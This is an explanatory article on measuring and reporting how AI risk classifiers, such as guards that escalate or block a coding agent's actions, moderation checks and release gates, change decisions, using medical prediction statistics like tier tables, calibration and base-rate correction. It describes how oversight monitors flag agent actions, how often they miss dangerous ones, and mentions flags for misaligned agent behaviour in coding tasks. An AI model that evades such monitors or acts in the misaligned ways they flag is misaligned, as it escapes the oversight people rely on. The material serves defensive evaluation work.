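# Reporting how much an AI risk classifier changes deployment and escalation decisions

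## What does an AI risk classifier decide, and what is its effect compared with?

An AI risk classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that gives each case a risk score, which should be higher the more likely the case is to be harmful. A case may be a user's prompt, a command that a software agent is about to run, a customer's account, or a whole model awaiting release. Companies that run large AI systems handle far more cases than their staff could read, so they decide most of them by score and have staff review the rest.

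Developers tend to report how many harmful cases such classifiers catch and how many harmless ones they flag by mistake. These accuracy figures don't show whether the classifier changed what anyone did. Medical researchers have likewise built many statistical models that predict who will fall ill, but have rarely checked whether doctors who use them treat patients differently. In *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, Steyerberg, Moons and colleagues (2013) searched six leading medical journals for the years 2006 to 2009 and found 61 papers that developed a model, 21 that tested one on new patients, and two that analysed its effect in practice. Most methods for measuring such effects also come from medical statistics.

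### From score to treatment

A risk score affects decisions only after somebody chooses a cut point, the value at which one treatment ends and the next begins. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of guards for software agents, uses one of the simplest possible arrangements, in which a language model or a fixed rule rates each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions that score below the cut point run, and the rest go to a person. Escalation means passing a case to someone with the authority to decide it, and a tier is a range of scores whose cases all get the same treatment.

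Many systems have more than two tiers. The auditor in *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) rates the risk of an agent's actions from 0 to 1. It can allow a case at a risk of up to 0.20, hand it to a person from 0.55 and block it from 0.75. It also reports its uncertainty, and when that is too high, it can't immediately allow or block the case. Unclear cases go on to further checks. The designers fixed these thresholds before they ran their evaluation. Thresholds chosen after seeing the results make a classifier look better than it is.

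Rating an action's risk and deciding how to handle it are separate choices, and *AgentTrust* (2026) separates them explicitly. It has five risk levels, from none to critical, and four verdicts: allow, warn, block and review. Review means escalation to a person or to a second policy. An action with a "warn" verdict still runs, so an operator could move thousands of actions from "allow" to "warn" without stopping any of them.

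### Decisions about cases and decisions about releases

In a single case, one score can be used for several decisions. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes how OpenAI sorts requests by risk. Its mildest response to a user who may be breaking the rules is to delay the answer while it runs more checks. When OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier the developer assigned to that user. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model.

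The decision may concern an answer, a person or a whole customer, and the harm from a mistake differs for each. A needless block is worse than a needless delay, since OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Some cases also reach a human reviewer. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes automated review of biology answers that look unsafe, with human review when needed.

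When a classifier monitors an agent, its effect also depends on when it raises a flag. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check on whether an agent is following its user's instructions in consequential matters, such as moving sensitive data or deleting things. A flag means that the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that anyone did wrong. The check runs alongside the agent and can stop the conversation, but if an action has already finished, stopping does not undo it and can change only what the agent does next.

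Release-level decisions determine whether to ship, restrict or withhold a whole model. OpenAI faced one in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely deployed model at that point. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached that level and released it with added safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI required "blocking" alignment evaluations before its staff could use the model more broadly. Gating means making an action or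 a release conditional on a test result, as OpenAI did with these evaluations.

Decisions about single cases and decisions about a model's release affect each other. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Totalling the flags on single cases thus gave evidence about the model. The release in turn affected single cases, because Astra shipped with a more conservative refusal boundary for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A month of agent actions provides enough cases to calculate rates, but a company decides on a given release only once or a few times, which is too few to calculate an error rate.

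### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a coding agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier scores every action, and two cut points divide the scores into three tiers.

| Tier | Treatment | Actions | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | 980,000 | 98 | 979,902 |
| Middle | Escalate | 18,000 | 252 | 17,748 |
| High | Block | 2,000 | 650 | 1,350 |

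If "flagged" covers every action that the policy does not allow outright, the month's actions fit in a two-by-two table with totals.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (middle and high tiers) | 902 | 19,098 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged (low tier) | 98 | 979,902 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 902 of 1,000, or 90.2%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19,098 of 999,000, or 1.9%. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 902 of 20,000, or 4.5%.

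Reviewers of flagged cases can observe a classifier's precision but not its recall, and the two can differ enormously when harm is rare. A real medical model shows how much precision depends on the base rate. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. With the cut point at a 10% probability, the model flagged 414 of them, along with 164 of the 460 women whose tumours were benign. Its false positive rate of 36% was almost nineteen times that of the invented coding classifier, yet 72% of its flags were right, against 4.5% of the coding classifier's. Its precision was higher because about half the women had cancer, while only one agent action in a thousand is harmful. On the agent's million actions, the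 tumour model's error rates would produce some 357,000 flags, of which about one in 370 would be for a harmful action.

Changing the cut point changes all of these figures except the base rate, so a recall figure is almost meaningless without its cut point. If only the high tier counts as flagged, recall in the example falls to 65%, the false positive rate falls to 0.14% and precision rises to 32.5%, although the scores and the month are the same.

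The example also assumes that the operator knows whether each action is bad, which no real operator does. Nobody inspects 980,000 allowed actions to find the 98 bad ones. Researchers instead use labelled samples, which may not resemble ordinary traffic. The 125 labelled actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity* were deliberately skewed towards hard cases. Such a set is useful for finding where a guard fails, but precision measured on it would not apply to a normal month, because the base rate of bad actions is different.

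### Compared with what?

In the invented month, the policy blocks 2,000 actions and escalates 18,000. How large an effect that is depends on what would have happened to those actions under the policy used without the classifier. That policy is the comparator.

If the operator would otherwise have let the agent run unchecked, the classifier changes the treatment of 20,000 actions. Of these, 902 are harmful and are now blocked or sent to a person instead of running. The classifier therefore adds both safety and friction. If the operator would otherwise have asked a person before every action, the classifier changes nothing for the 18,000 escalated actions, but it removes human review from the other 982,000. It blocks 2,000 of those and lets 980,000 run, including 98 harmful ones. This removes a great deal of friction but may reduce safety, depending on how many of the 98 a person would have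 caught.

People who approve an AI agent's actions all day may catch few of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts and that, over time, they stop paying close attention. The 93% alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the actions may well deserve approval. Anthropic built a two-stage classifier to take over these approvals, and it missed 17% of dangerous actions in a test on 52 real cases. Anthropic calls that a substantial improvement for someone who had turned the prompts off, but arguably a regression for someone who reviews each action carefully.

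An older automatic rule can also be the comparator. Suppose the operator already had a list of forbidden commands that stopped the same 2,000 actions as the high tier. The tier would then change nothing, although its recall and precision would be unchanged. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, notes that a medical model may rank patients well and give accurate probabilities but still be useless because it adds nothing to existing policy. According to the review, a model can also be useless when most of its predictions fall outside the range where a decision would change. For example, if every action of some agent scored between 0.02 and 0.15, and the lowest cut point were 0.20, the classifier could rank the actions perfectly and never trigger anything.

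Van Calster and colleagues compare a model with at least two crude policies, intervening in every case and intervening in none. Earlier practice is often harder to improve on, because people already sort cases by risk without a model. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) define a model's impact as its value beyond current decision making. In their trial of a model that predicts nausea after surgery, doctors who never saw the predictions also matched preventive treatment to patients' risk, though they may have partly learned to do so from colleagues who did see them.

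So only the changed decisions can have an effect. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that investigated 60 cases a fraud classifier had already scored. In 52 of them, the agent's verdict matched the classifier's decision. The agent reversed the other eight decisions, correcting two errors and making six right decisions wrong, so the number of correct decisions fell from 43 to 39. The agent's accuracy of 65% might have looked respectable without the comparison to the classifier's score, which reached 71.7% with a plain cut point at 0.5.

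### What a report has to show

To show that a classifier improves decisions, a report needs evidence for three claims. The first is that the classifier's tiers differ in risk. The second is that acting on the tiers does enough good to justify the false alarms, the reviewers' time and the harm let through. The third is that decisions and outcomes change in practice.

A classifier can sort actions well by risk without its blocks leaving the operator better off. In the invented example, the rate of harm rises from 0.01% in the low tier to 1.4% in the middle tier and 32.5% in the high tier, which is excellent sorting. An operator might still do better without the blocks if wrongly blocked actions are very damaging. Van Calster and colleagues state that good statistical performance alone cannot justify using a model, and they recommend measures such as net benefit, which weighs true positives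 against false positives by how much each matters.

The third claim, that the classifier changes decisions and that outcomes improve as a result, needs observation. Steyerberg and colleagues point out that a model can influence outcomes only when people manage cases differently because of it, and different management may still not help. Kappen and colleagues studied one model twice. In the first study, 79 anaesthetists treated more than 12,000 patients, and those who saw the predicted risk on screen gave more preventive drugs, but nausea did not become less common. In the second, the screen also showed a recommended treatment, and both prescribing and nausea improved, although the researchers compared periods before and after the change, a weaker design than the randomised first study. Changes in care that bring patients little benefit seem to be common. *Impact of a Clinical Decision Model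 for Febrile Children*, a randomised trial in an emergency department, reports results in line with earlier studies, in which such models affected the process of care but had only sparse effects on patients. For the coding agent, 18,000 escalations would count as changed decisions when compared with a policy of allowing everything. If the reviewers then approved all 252 harmful actions among them, the escalations would have prevented no harm.

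## How can a report show that the score sorts cases into different risks?

The plainest evidence that the score sorts cases by risk is a tier table, which gives each tier's number of cases, rate of harm and share of all harmful cases. The table below covers the coding agent's month.

| Tier | Treatment | Actions | Harmful | Rate of harm | Share of all harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow | 980,000 | 98 | 0.01% | 9.8% |
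| Middle | Escalate | 18,000 | 252 | 1.4% | 25.2% |
| High | Block | 2,000 | 650 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

The rate of harm is a tier's harmful actions divided by all the actions in that tier. An action in the high tier is 3,250 times as likely to be harmful as one in the low tier. The last column shows each tier's share of the month's 1,000 harmful actions. Almost a tenth of them are in the low tier, whose actions the operator lets run, even though that tier's rate of harm looks negligible.

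Either column can look good while the policy is poor. If the operator raised the upper cut point until the high tier held only 20 actions, 19 of them harmful, the tier's rate of harm would rise to 95%. But the tier would hold only 1.9% of the harmful actions, and reviewers would have to find the 631 that had dropped out of it among nearly 20,000 escalated actions. If the operator instead lowered the cut point until the high tier held every action, the tier would contain every harmful action, but its rate of harm would be 0.1%, the base rate.

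### Seizures after stroke

A real table shows how much the two columns can differ. *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 6,586 stroke patients in American intensive care units, 493 of whom had a seizure in hospital. Its model predicts a seizure from five facts available within a day of admission, such as age and temperature. The paper sets cut points at predicted risks of 5% and 10%.

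| Tier | Predicted risk | Patients | Seizures | Rate | Share of all seizures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 5% | 1,763 | 60 | 3.4% | 12% |
| Middle | 5% to 10% | 3,692 | 250 | 6.8% | 51% |
| High | Over 10% | 1,131 | 183 | 16.2% | 37% |

The seizure rate rises steadily across the tiers, and high-tier patients had seizures almost five times as often as low-tier patients. But only 37% of the seizures occurred in the high tier, while half occurred in the middle tier, which had a lower rate but more than three times as many patients. A hospital that reserved continuous brain monitoring for the high tier would monitor 17% of these patients and miss most of the seizures.

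The researchers had set aside 1,976 of the patients while they built the model. In that group the three rates were 2.6%, 7.1% and 16.7%, so the model still separated patients by risk. But these patients came from the same hospitals as the rest, and nobody has yet tested the model elsewhere.

The table also depends on how hospitals recorded seizures. Zhang and colleagues counted a seizure when the record held a diagnosis code for one, which leaves out seizures without convulsions. They warn that sicker patients may have had more brain recordings, and so more recorded seizures. A classifier's operator can produce the same bias by having reviewers examine high-scoring actions more closely than low-scoring ones. Part of the high tier's higher recorded rate of harm would then come from the closer review.

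### Plotting the scores by outcome

Unlike a tier table, which shows only what happens at the chosen cut points, a risk distribution plot shows all the scores. To draw one, the analyst plots the spread of scores separately for harmful and harmless cases and marks the cut points with vertical lines.

The plot can be a histogram, a density plot or a violin plot. A histogram counts the cases in each interval of scores, so its shape depends partly on the intervals chosen. A density plot replaces the bars with a smooth curve, which is easier to compare across groups but can hide detail. A language model that rates actions from 0 to 100 may give round numbers more often, and smoothing would blur those spikes. A violin plot turns the density curve on its side and mirrors it, so that several groups fit next to each other. Van Calster and colleagues, who consider a plot of this kind essential to a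 report, drew violin plots for their ovarian tumour model. Most benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the malignant ones mostly had moderate to high risks and were much more spread out.

If the area under each group's curve is one, the area under the harmful curve to the right of a cut point is the recall, and the area under the harmless curve to the right of that point is the false positive rate. Where the curves overlap, moving a cut point trades missed harm for false alarms. Scaling the curves this way hides the base rate. The coding agent's 1,000 harmful actions and 999,000 harmless ones would fill equal areas, and a reader could easily assume that most actions to the right of the upper cut point were harmful. The report should therefore print the number of cases in each group beside the plot.

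### The predictiveness curve

The predictiveness curve accounts for the base rate because it includes all cases, harmful and harmless. The analyst orders them from lowest to highest predicted risk and plots each one's risk against its percentile. The name comes from work on cancer markers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center. In *Evaluating the predictiveness of a continuous marker* (2007), Huang, Pepe and Feng argued that a marker's capacity to predict is related to how the risks it predicts are distributed across a population, and they proposed the curve to show that distribution. Bura and Gastwirth had already published the idea in 2001 as a "binary regression quantile plot". Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, credits them with first using the area between such a curve and the average risk as a measure.

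Pepe, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating the Predictiveness of a Marker with Its Performance as a Classifier*, drew the curve for 5,519 men who had a prostate biopsy, 4.7% of whom had high-grade cancer. To find the share of cases above a cut point, the reader finds that risk on the vertical axis, moves across to the curve and reads the percentile below. A risk of 20% is at the 97.8th percentile, so 2.2% of the men had a predicted risk of at least 20%. A risk of 2% is at the 39th percentile. The reader can also start from a percentile. The 90th percentile corresponds to a risk of 10.4%, so a clinic able to biopsy only a tenth of the men would use 10.4% as its cut point.

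Those two cut points divide the men into tiers. If a risk of 20% is high enough to justify a biopsy and 2% is low enough to skip one, the model gives a clear decision for about 41% of the men and leaves 58.8% in between. Pepe and colleagues also simulated a much stronger marker, which left only 23.3% in between. The share in between also depends on the cut points. With cut points at 5% and 10%, the original model leaves 25% of the men in between, though its predictions are the same.

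The last column of the tier table can be calculated from areas under the curve. In *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* (2010), So and Sham show that the share of all cases of a disease that occur among the people at highest risk equals the area under their part of the curve divided by the total area. The total area equals the base rate. For the coding agent's three tiers, the curve has three flat steps: 0.01% up to the 98th percentile, 1.4% from there to percentile 99.8, and 32.5% above that. The top step covers 0.2% of the actions, so its area is 0.002 × 0.325 = 0.00065. Dividing this by the base rate of 0.001 gives 65%, which matches the table.

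A curve also shows whether a score is better at identifying low-risk cases or high-risk ones. Gleiss compared two ways of predicting death among 578 hospital patients with Covid-19, one from age and one from a set of blood measurements. The total area between the curve and the average risk was almost identical for both, at 0.133 and 0.132. But age was better at identifying patients at low risk, and the blood measurements were better at identifying those at high risk. An operator who wants to allow most actions without review needs a score that is good at identifying low-risk actions, while one who wants to block actions without review needs a score that is good at identifying high-risk ones.

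All these readings require that the sample of cases is representative and that the predicted risks are calibrated, meaning they agree with observed frequencies. Many AI classifiers give a score that hasn't been converted to a probability. In that case, the analyst can plot the observed rate of harm in each band of scores, as in the staircase above.

### What AUROC leaves out

Reports often use a single number, the AUROC, to summarize how well a classifier's score sorts cases. The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every cut point. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

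AUROC is a good measure of ranking, but it uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from their tumour model by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. An AI operator could cause the same problem by switching to a classifier version that gives lower scores without changing the cut points. The AUROC could be as high as before even though no cases reached the high tier.

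Unlike precision, AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. In *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), two groups of patients have the same AUROC of 0.934. At the same recall and false positive rate, precision is 94.4% in the group where half the patients have the disease and 47.2% in the group where one in twenty has it. The coding agent's three tiers alone give a high AUROC, about 0.95, but two of every three blocks still stop a harmless action.

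Even a complete ROC curve does not show which risk threshold each point corresponds to. Pepe and colleagues marked the 20% risk threshold on the ROC curves of three models and found it in a different place on each. Without those marks, a reader could not have compared the models at that threshold, as a clinic using a 20% rule would need to do.

### The dispute over precision and recall

When harm is rare, many researchers recommend the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall, instead of the ROC curve. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, says that the ROC curve can mislead when one class is much larger than the other and that the precision-recall curve may then be preferable. The area under the precision-recall curve, the AUPRC, depends on the base rate. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) took 100 positive and 100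 negative scores and repeated each negative 99 times, which lowered the base rate from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, the usual estimate of the AUPRC, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The classifier ranked cases equally well in both sets, and 0.354 is still far better than the roughly 0.01 that a random ranking would have scored on the second set.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, set out to refute the claim that the AUPRC is the better measure for rare events. They rewrote both areas in terms of the false positive rate, FPR(t), at a cut point t:

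AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × E[FPR(t) / share of cases scoring above t]

E is the average over the harmful cases, with t set to each one's score in turn. The main difference between the formulas is that the AUPRC divides the false positive rate by the share of cases scoring above t. At the coding agent's upper cut point that share is 0.2%, so the false positive rate is multiplied by 500. At the lower cut point the share is 2%, so it is multiplied by 50. Correcting mistakes among the highest scores therefore raises the AUPRC most, while the AUROC rises by the same amount for any neighbouring pair of cases that is swapped out of the wrong order.

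The choice then depends on which mistakes matter more, and the rarity of harm doesn't determine that. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC where false positives are much worse than misses, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. They recommend AUROC where misses are the greater danger, as in a cancer test, because the harmful cases most likely to be missed have low scores. AUPRC therefore seems better suited to a classifier that blocks accounts automatically, and AUROC to one that screens for rare catastrophic requests, even though harm is rare in both.

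They also found that optimizing for overall AUPRC can disadvantage groups with low base rates. In a simulation with two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly picked whichever change to the scores raised the overall AUPRC most. The gains went mainly to the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the ranking within the 1% group got worse. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar base rates. A developer whose classifier covers both common fraud and very rare weapons requests would still have reason to check each kind of harm separately.

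The belief that they attacked seems to have spread largely by repetition. A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that made the claim, 167 of them without a citation. Of the other 257, 135 cited no paper that argues for it.

This argument is about using a single number to choose between models, and McDermott and colleagues accept that the curves can inform the people who deploy a model. But precision-recall and ROC curves usually don't show cut points, and dividing every score by 100 changes neither the AUPRC nor the area under the ROC curve. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a contest to detect early growths in the gullet, adds that neither area shows the burden of false alarms. The tier table does, with 1,350 harmless actions blocked and 17,748 escalated.

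### When harm is rare

When harm is rare, a linear axis hides differences between small risks. If the axis reaches 32.5%, the low tier's 0.01% and the base rate of 0.1% both look like zero. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by ten, separates them. The horizontal axis of a predictiveness curve has a similar problem, because every case the coding agent's operator escalates or blocks falls in the last 2% of its width. Plotting the share of cases above each score on a logarithmic scale expands that part. However, areas on such a plot no longer correspond to shares of harm, and a logarithmic axis can't show a tier with no observed harm, so the report must include the tier table with the plot.

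Percentages also need counts beside them and an interval for each tier. Baygin and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which suits small proportions because it never goes below zero. For an observed rate p among n cases its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the seizure model's 1,976 set-aside patients, the formula gives 1.6% to 4.3% in the low tier, 5.7% to 8.7% in the middle tier and 13.1% to 21.0% in the high tier. The intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the tiers differ in risk.

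The rate of harm in an AI classifier's low tier is much harder to estimate. Suppose the coding agent's operator has reviewers check every flagged action and a random 10,000 of the 980,000 allowed ones, and they find one harmful action among the 10,000. The interval for that rate runs from about 0.002% to 0.057%, or from 17 to 555 harmful actions in the month. Recall could then be between 62% and 98%. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful actions in the sample, the upper limit would still be about 376 for the month.

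These intervals assume that cases are independent, but an agent's actions often aren't. If 650 harmful actions came from ten runaway sessions, the operator would know much less about the high tier than if the actions were independent. Baygin and colleagues had a similar problem, with many measurements from a few participants, so they resampled whole participants instead of single measurements. For an agent, the analyst would resample whole sessions or accounts.

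Because harmful cases are scarce, developers often build test sets with a much higher share of them than live traffic has. A tier table computed directly from such a set is badly wrong. Drawing 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions at random from the coding agent's month would give, on average, these results:

| Tier | Harmful | Harmless | Rate of harm in the test set | Rate of harm after reweighting |
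|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 981 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| Middle | 252 | 17.8 | 93.4% | 1.4% |
| High | 650 | 1.35 | 99.8% | 32.5% |

To reweight, the analyst counts each harmless action 999 times, because the month had 999,000 of them and the set has 1,000. Each tier's share of all harmful actions needs no correction. Pepe and colleagues note that an analyst can estimate risks from this kind of sample only if the base rate is known, and that the result is sensitive to it. If the true base rate were 0.05%, the high tier's rate of harm would be 19.4%. Huang and Pepe (2009), in *A parametric ROC model based approach for evaluating the predictiveness*, worked out how to estimate the predictiveness curve from such samples using the ROC curve. Their approach also lets researchers combine populations with similar ROC curves but different base rates.

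Reweighting also magnifies the effect of chance. The high tier contains 1.35 harmless test actions on average, so in a real test set it might contain none, one or two. The tier's estimated rate of harm would then be 100%, 39% or 25%. A developer who wants to know how often a block is wrong therefore needs many more harmless cases than harmful ones. Weighting by the base rate also fails when the developer has picked unusually hard harmless cases, as in the test set of *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Each case then needs a weight based on its own chance of selection.

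Small numbers also make it easy to find flattering cut points after seeing the results. Baygin and colleagues applied five rules for choosing a cut point to one set of simulated scores. Recall ranged from 78% to 95% and precision from 70% down to 35%, so an analyst could report whichever balance looked best. The researchers chose each cut point on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The cut point with the lowest cost on the first half did not have the lowest cost on the second.

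Zhang and colleagues say they chose their 5% and 10% cut points in advance, for ease of clinical interpretation. But they also say they based the tiers on the distribution of predicted probabilities, and they describe 5% as approximating the overall seizure rate, which was 7.5%. A dated protocol would show whether they chose the cut points before they had the predictions.

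## How well calibrated must the score be?

How well calibrated a classifier must be depends on what its operator does with the score. The seizure model's cut points of 5% and 10% are probabilities, so a hospital that acts at 10% assumes that about one in ten patients with that prediction will have a seizure. This is true only if the model is calibrated.

Ranking needs no calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Staff who can examine 20,000 actions a month can take the 20,000 with the highest scores. A tier table needs only the observed rate of harm in each tier.

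Calibration matters when the operator sets a cut point by weighing missed harms against needless escalations. Suppose that catching one harmful action is worth 99 needless escalations. Escalating is then worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds 1%, the threshold probability at which escalating and not escalating have equal expected loss. If the operator escalates everything that scores above 0.01, a score of 0.01 has to correspond to a 1% probability of harm. Errors far from the cut point don't change the decision, since an action with a score of 0.60 and a true probability of 0.30 goes to a reviewer either way. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a score as calibrated at r if a share r of the cases with that score have the outcome. The coding agent's classifier would need this property around its two cut points.

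### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, described a hierarchy of four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level implies the ones before it.

Mean calibration requires the average stated probability to equal the base rate. The usual check is to divide the number of harmful cases observed by the number expected, which is the sum of the stated probabilities. For the ovarian tumour model the ratio was 1.23, so 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted.

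Weak calibration also requires the right spread. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcomes on the stated probabilities,

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s)),

where s is the stated probability and p the fitted one. Weak calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme, too high for the riskiest cases and too low for the safest. If b is above 1, they are too close to the average.

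Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by calibration, requires that for every value of s, a share s of the cases with that stated probability are harmful. Strong calibration requires this for every combination of the facts that the classifier uses. For the coding agent, it would have to hold separately for deletions in a test folder and for deletions in a live database. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unachievable in practice and suggest checking calibration in important subgroups. A moderation classifier could be moderately calibrated overall but overstate the risk of prompts in one language and understate it in another.

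A calibration plot shows whether a classifier is moderately calibrated. It plots the observed rate against the stated probability, so a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. Analysts often divide the cases into ten groups of equal size, but that works badly when harm is rare. For the coding agent, each group would contain 100,000 actions, and the top group would mix all 20,000 flagged actions with 80,000 that the operator allows. The plot would show that group as a single point, hiding how well calibrated the scores are near both cut points. A smoothed curve, or groups defined by score ranges, avoids this problem.

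Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of cases in the group) × |observed rate − average stated probability|.

This average can hide an error at the cut point. Suppose the coding agent's classifier gives every action in a tier the same probability, as follows.

| Tier | Actions | Stated probability | Observed rate | Expected harmful | Observed harmful |
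|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 98 | 98 |
| Middle | 18,000 | 0.2% | 1.4% | 36 | 252 |
| High | 2,000 | 43.3% | 32.5% | 866 | 650 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Mean calibration is perfect because the errors in the two upper tiers cancel out. The ECE is 0.04 percentage points because 98% of the actions are in a tier with no error. But an operator who escalates actions with a stated probability of 1% or more would let every action in the middle tier run, including 252 harmful ones.

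Maximum calibration error, the largest error in any group, doesn't solve the problem. Here it is 10.8 percentage points and comes from the high tier, whose actions would be above the cut point with or without the error. A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. A classifier that gave every action a probability of 0.1% would have an ECE of zero but couldn't distinguish between any two actions.

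### Correcting for a changed base rate

A classifier calibrated on a half-harmful test set gives scores that are far too high for live traffic, but the operator can correct them with one multiplication. For cases with a score s, Bayes' rule gives

odds of harm at s = prior odds × (frequency of s among harmful cases / frequency of s among harmless cases).

The prior odds are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. The second factor does not depend on the base rate. If only the base rate changes, that factor is the same before and after, and dividing the new equation by the old one leaves

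new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

The prior odds of harm are 1 in the old data, where half the cases are harmful, and 1/999 in the new data, where 0.1% are. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 in the old data, so the odds in the new data are 9/999 and the probability of harm is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

| Score on half-harmful data | Old odds | Probability of harm at a 0.1% base rate |
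|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 90.9% |

An action therefore has to score 0.999 to have a 50% chance of being harmful. A classifier that rounds to two decimals would report both a 50% risk and a 91% risk as 1.00. The correction also magnifies small calibration errors. If cases that score 0.99 are harmful 99.5% of the time in the balanced data, their corrected probability is 16.6% instead of 9.0%. That error of half a percentage point would hardly show on a calibration plot.

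The correction assumes that harmful cases in live traffic have the same score distribution as harmful cases in the calibration data, and that the same holds for harmless cases. Researchers use the term "label shift" for a change that affects only the base rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, credit Saerens and colleagues with a way to adjust a classifier's outputs to new base rates, and Lipton and colleagues with a way to detect and correct such shifts. Like the reweighting of a tier table, the correction requires the true base rate and fails if the developer picked unusually hard harmless prompts. It also fails if the calibration set contains crude attacks that real attackers no longer use.

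The same arithmetic applies to flags. The odds that a flag is right equal the prior odds times recall divided by the false positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) applies a hypothetical defence against AI-generated impersonation in calls to 100,000 interactions at three base rates. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions.

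| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks stopped | Legitimate interactions interrupted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

The defence would have to interrupt one-tenth as many legitimate interactions to get back to about 47% precision at a 0.1% base rate. Alternatively, Ho and colleagues suggest running the checks only at moments such as a large transfer, where attacks make up a higher share of cases. They also recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, because operators rarely know the exact rate.

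### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

When the scores are wrong in other ways, the analyst can refit them to labelled cases. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters, much like the a and b above, and replaces each score with the probability on the curve. This can correct scores that are too high, too low or too extreme. The base-rate correction is a special case that changes only a. In the example above, it adds the logarithm of 1/999, or −6.9, to a.

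Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can only rise with the score, without assuming any particular curve. Suppose three neighbouring bands of 1,000 actions each have observed rates of harm of 2%, 6% and 4%. The last two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 5%. It can correct any distortion that keeps the cases in order, but it needs more data than a method that assumes a curve, because it estimates each step only from the cases within it. If the three highest-scoring cases in a small calibration set all happen to be harmful, it gives them a probability of 100%.

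Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't make a classifier better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. Platt scaling keeps the cases in the same order, and isotonic regression can change the order only by giving the same score to cases that had different ones. If the base rate in the labelled cases differs from the deployment's, the analyst also has to correct for the difference after calibrating.

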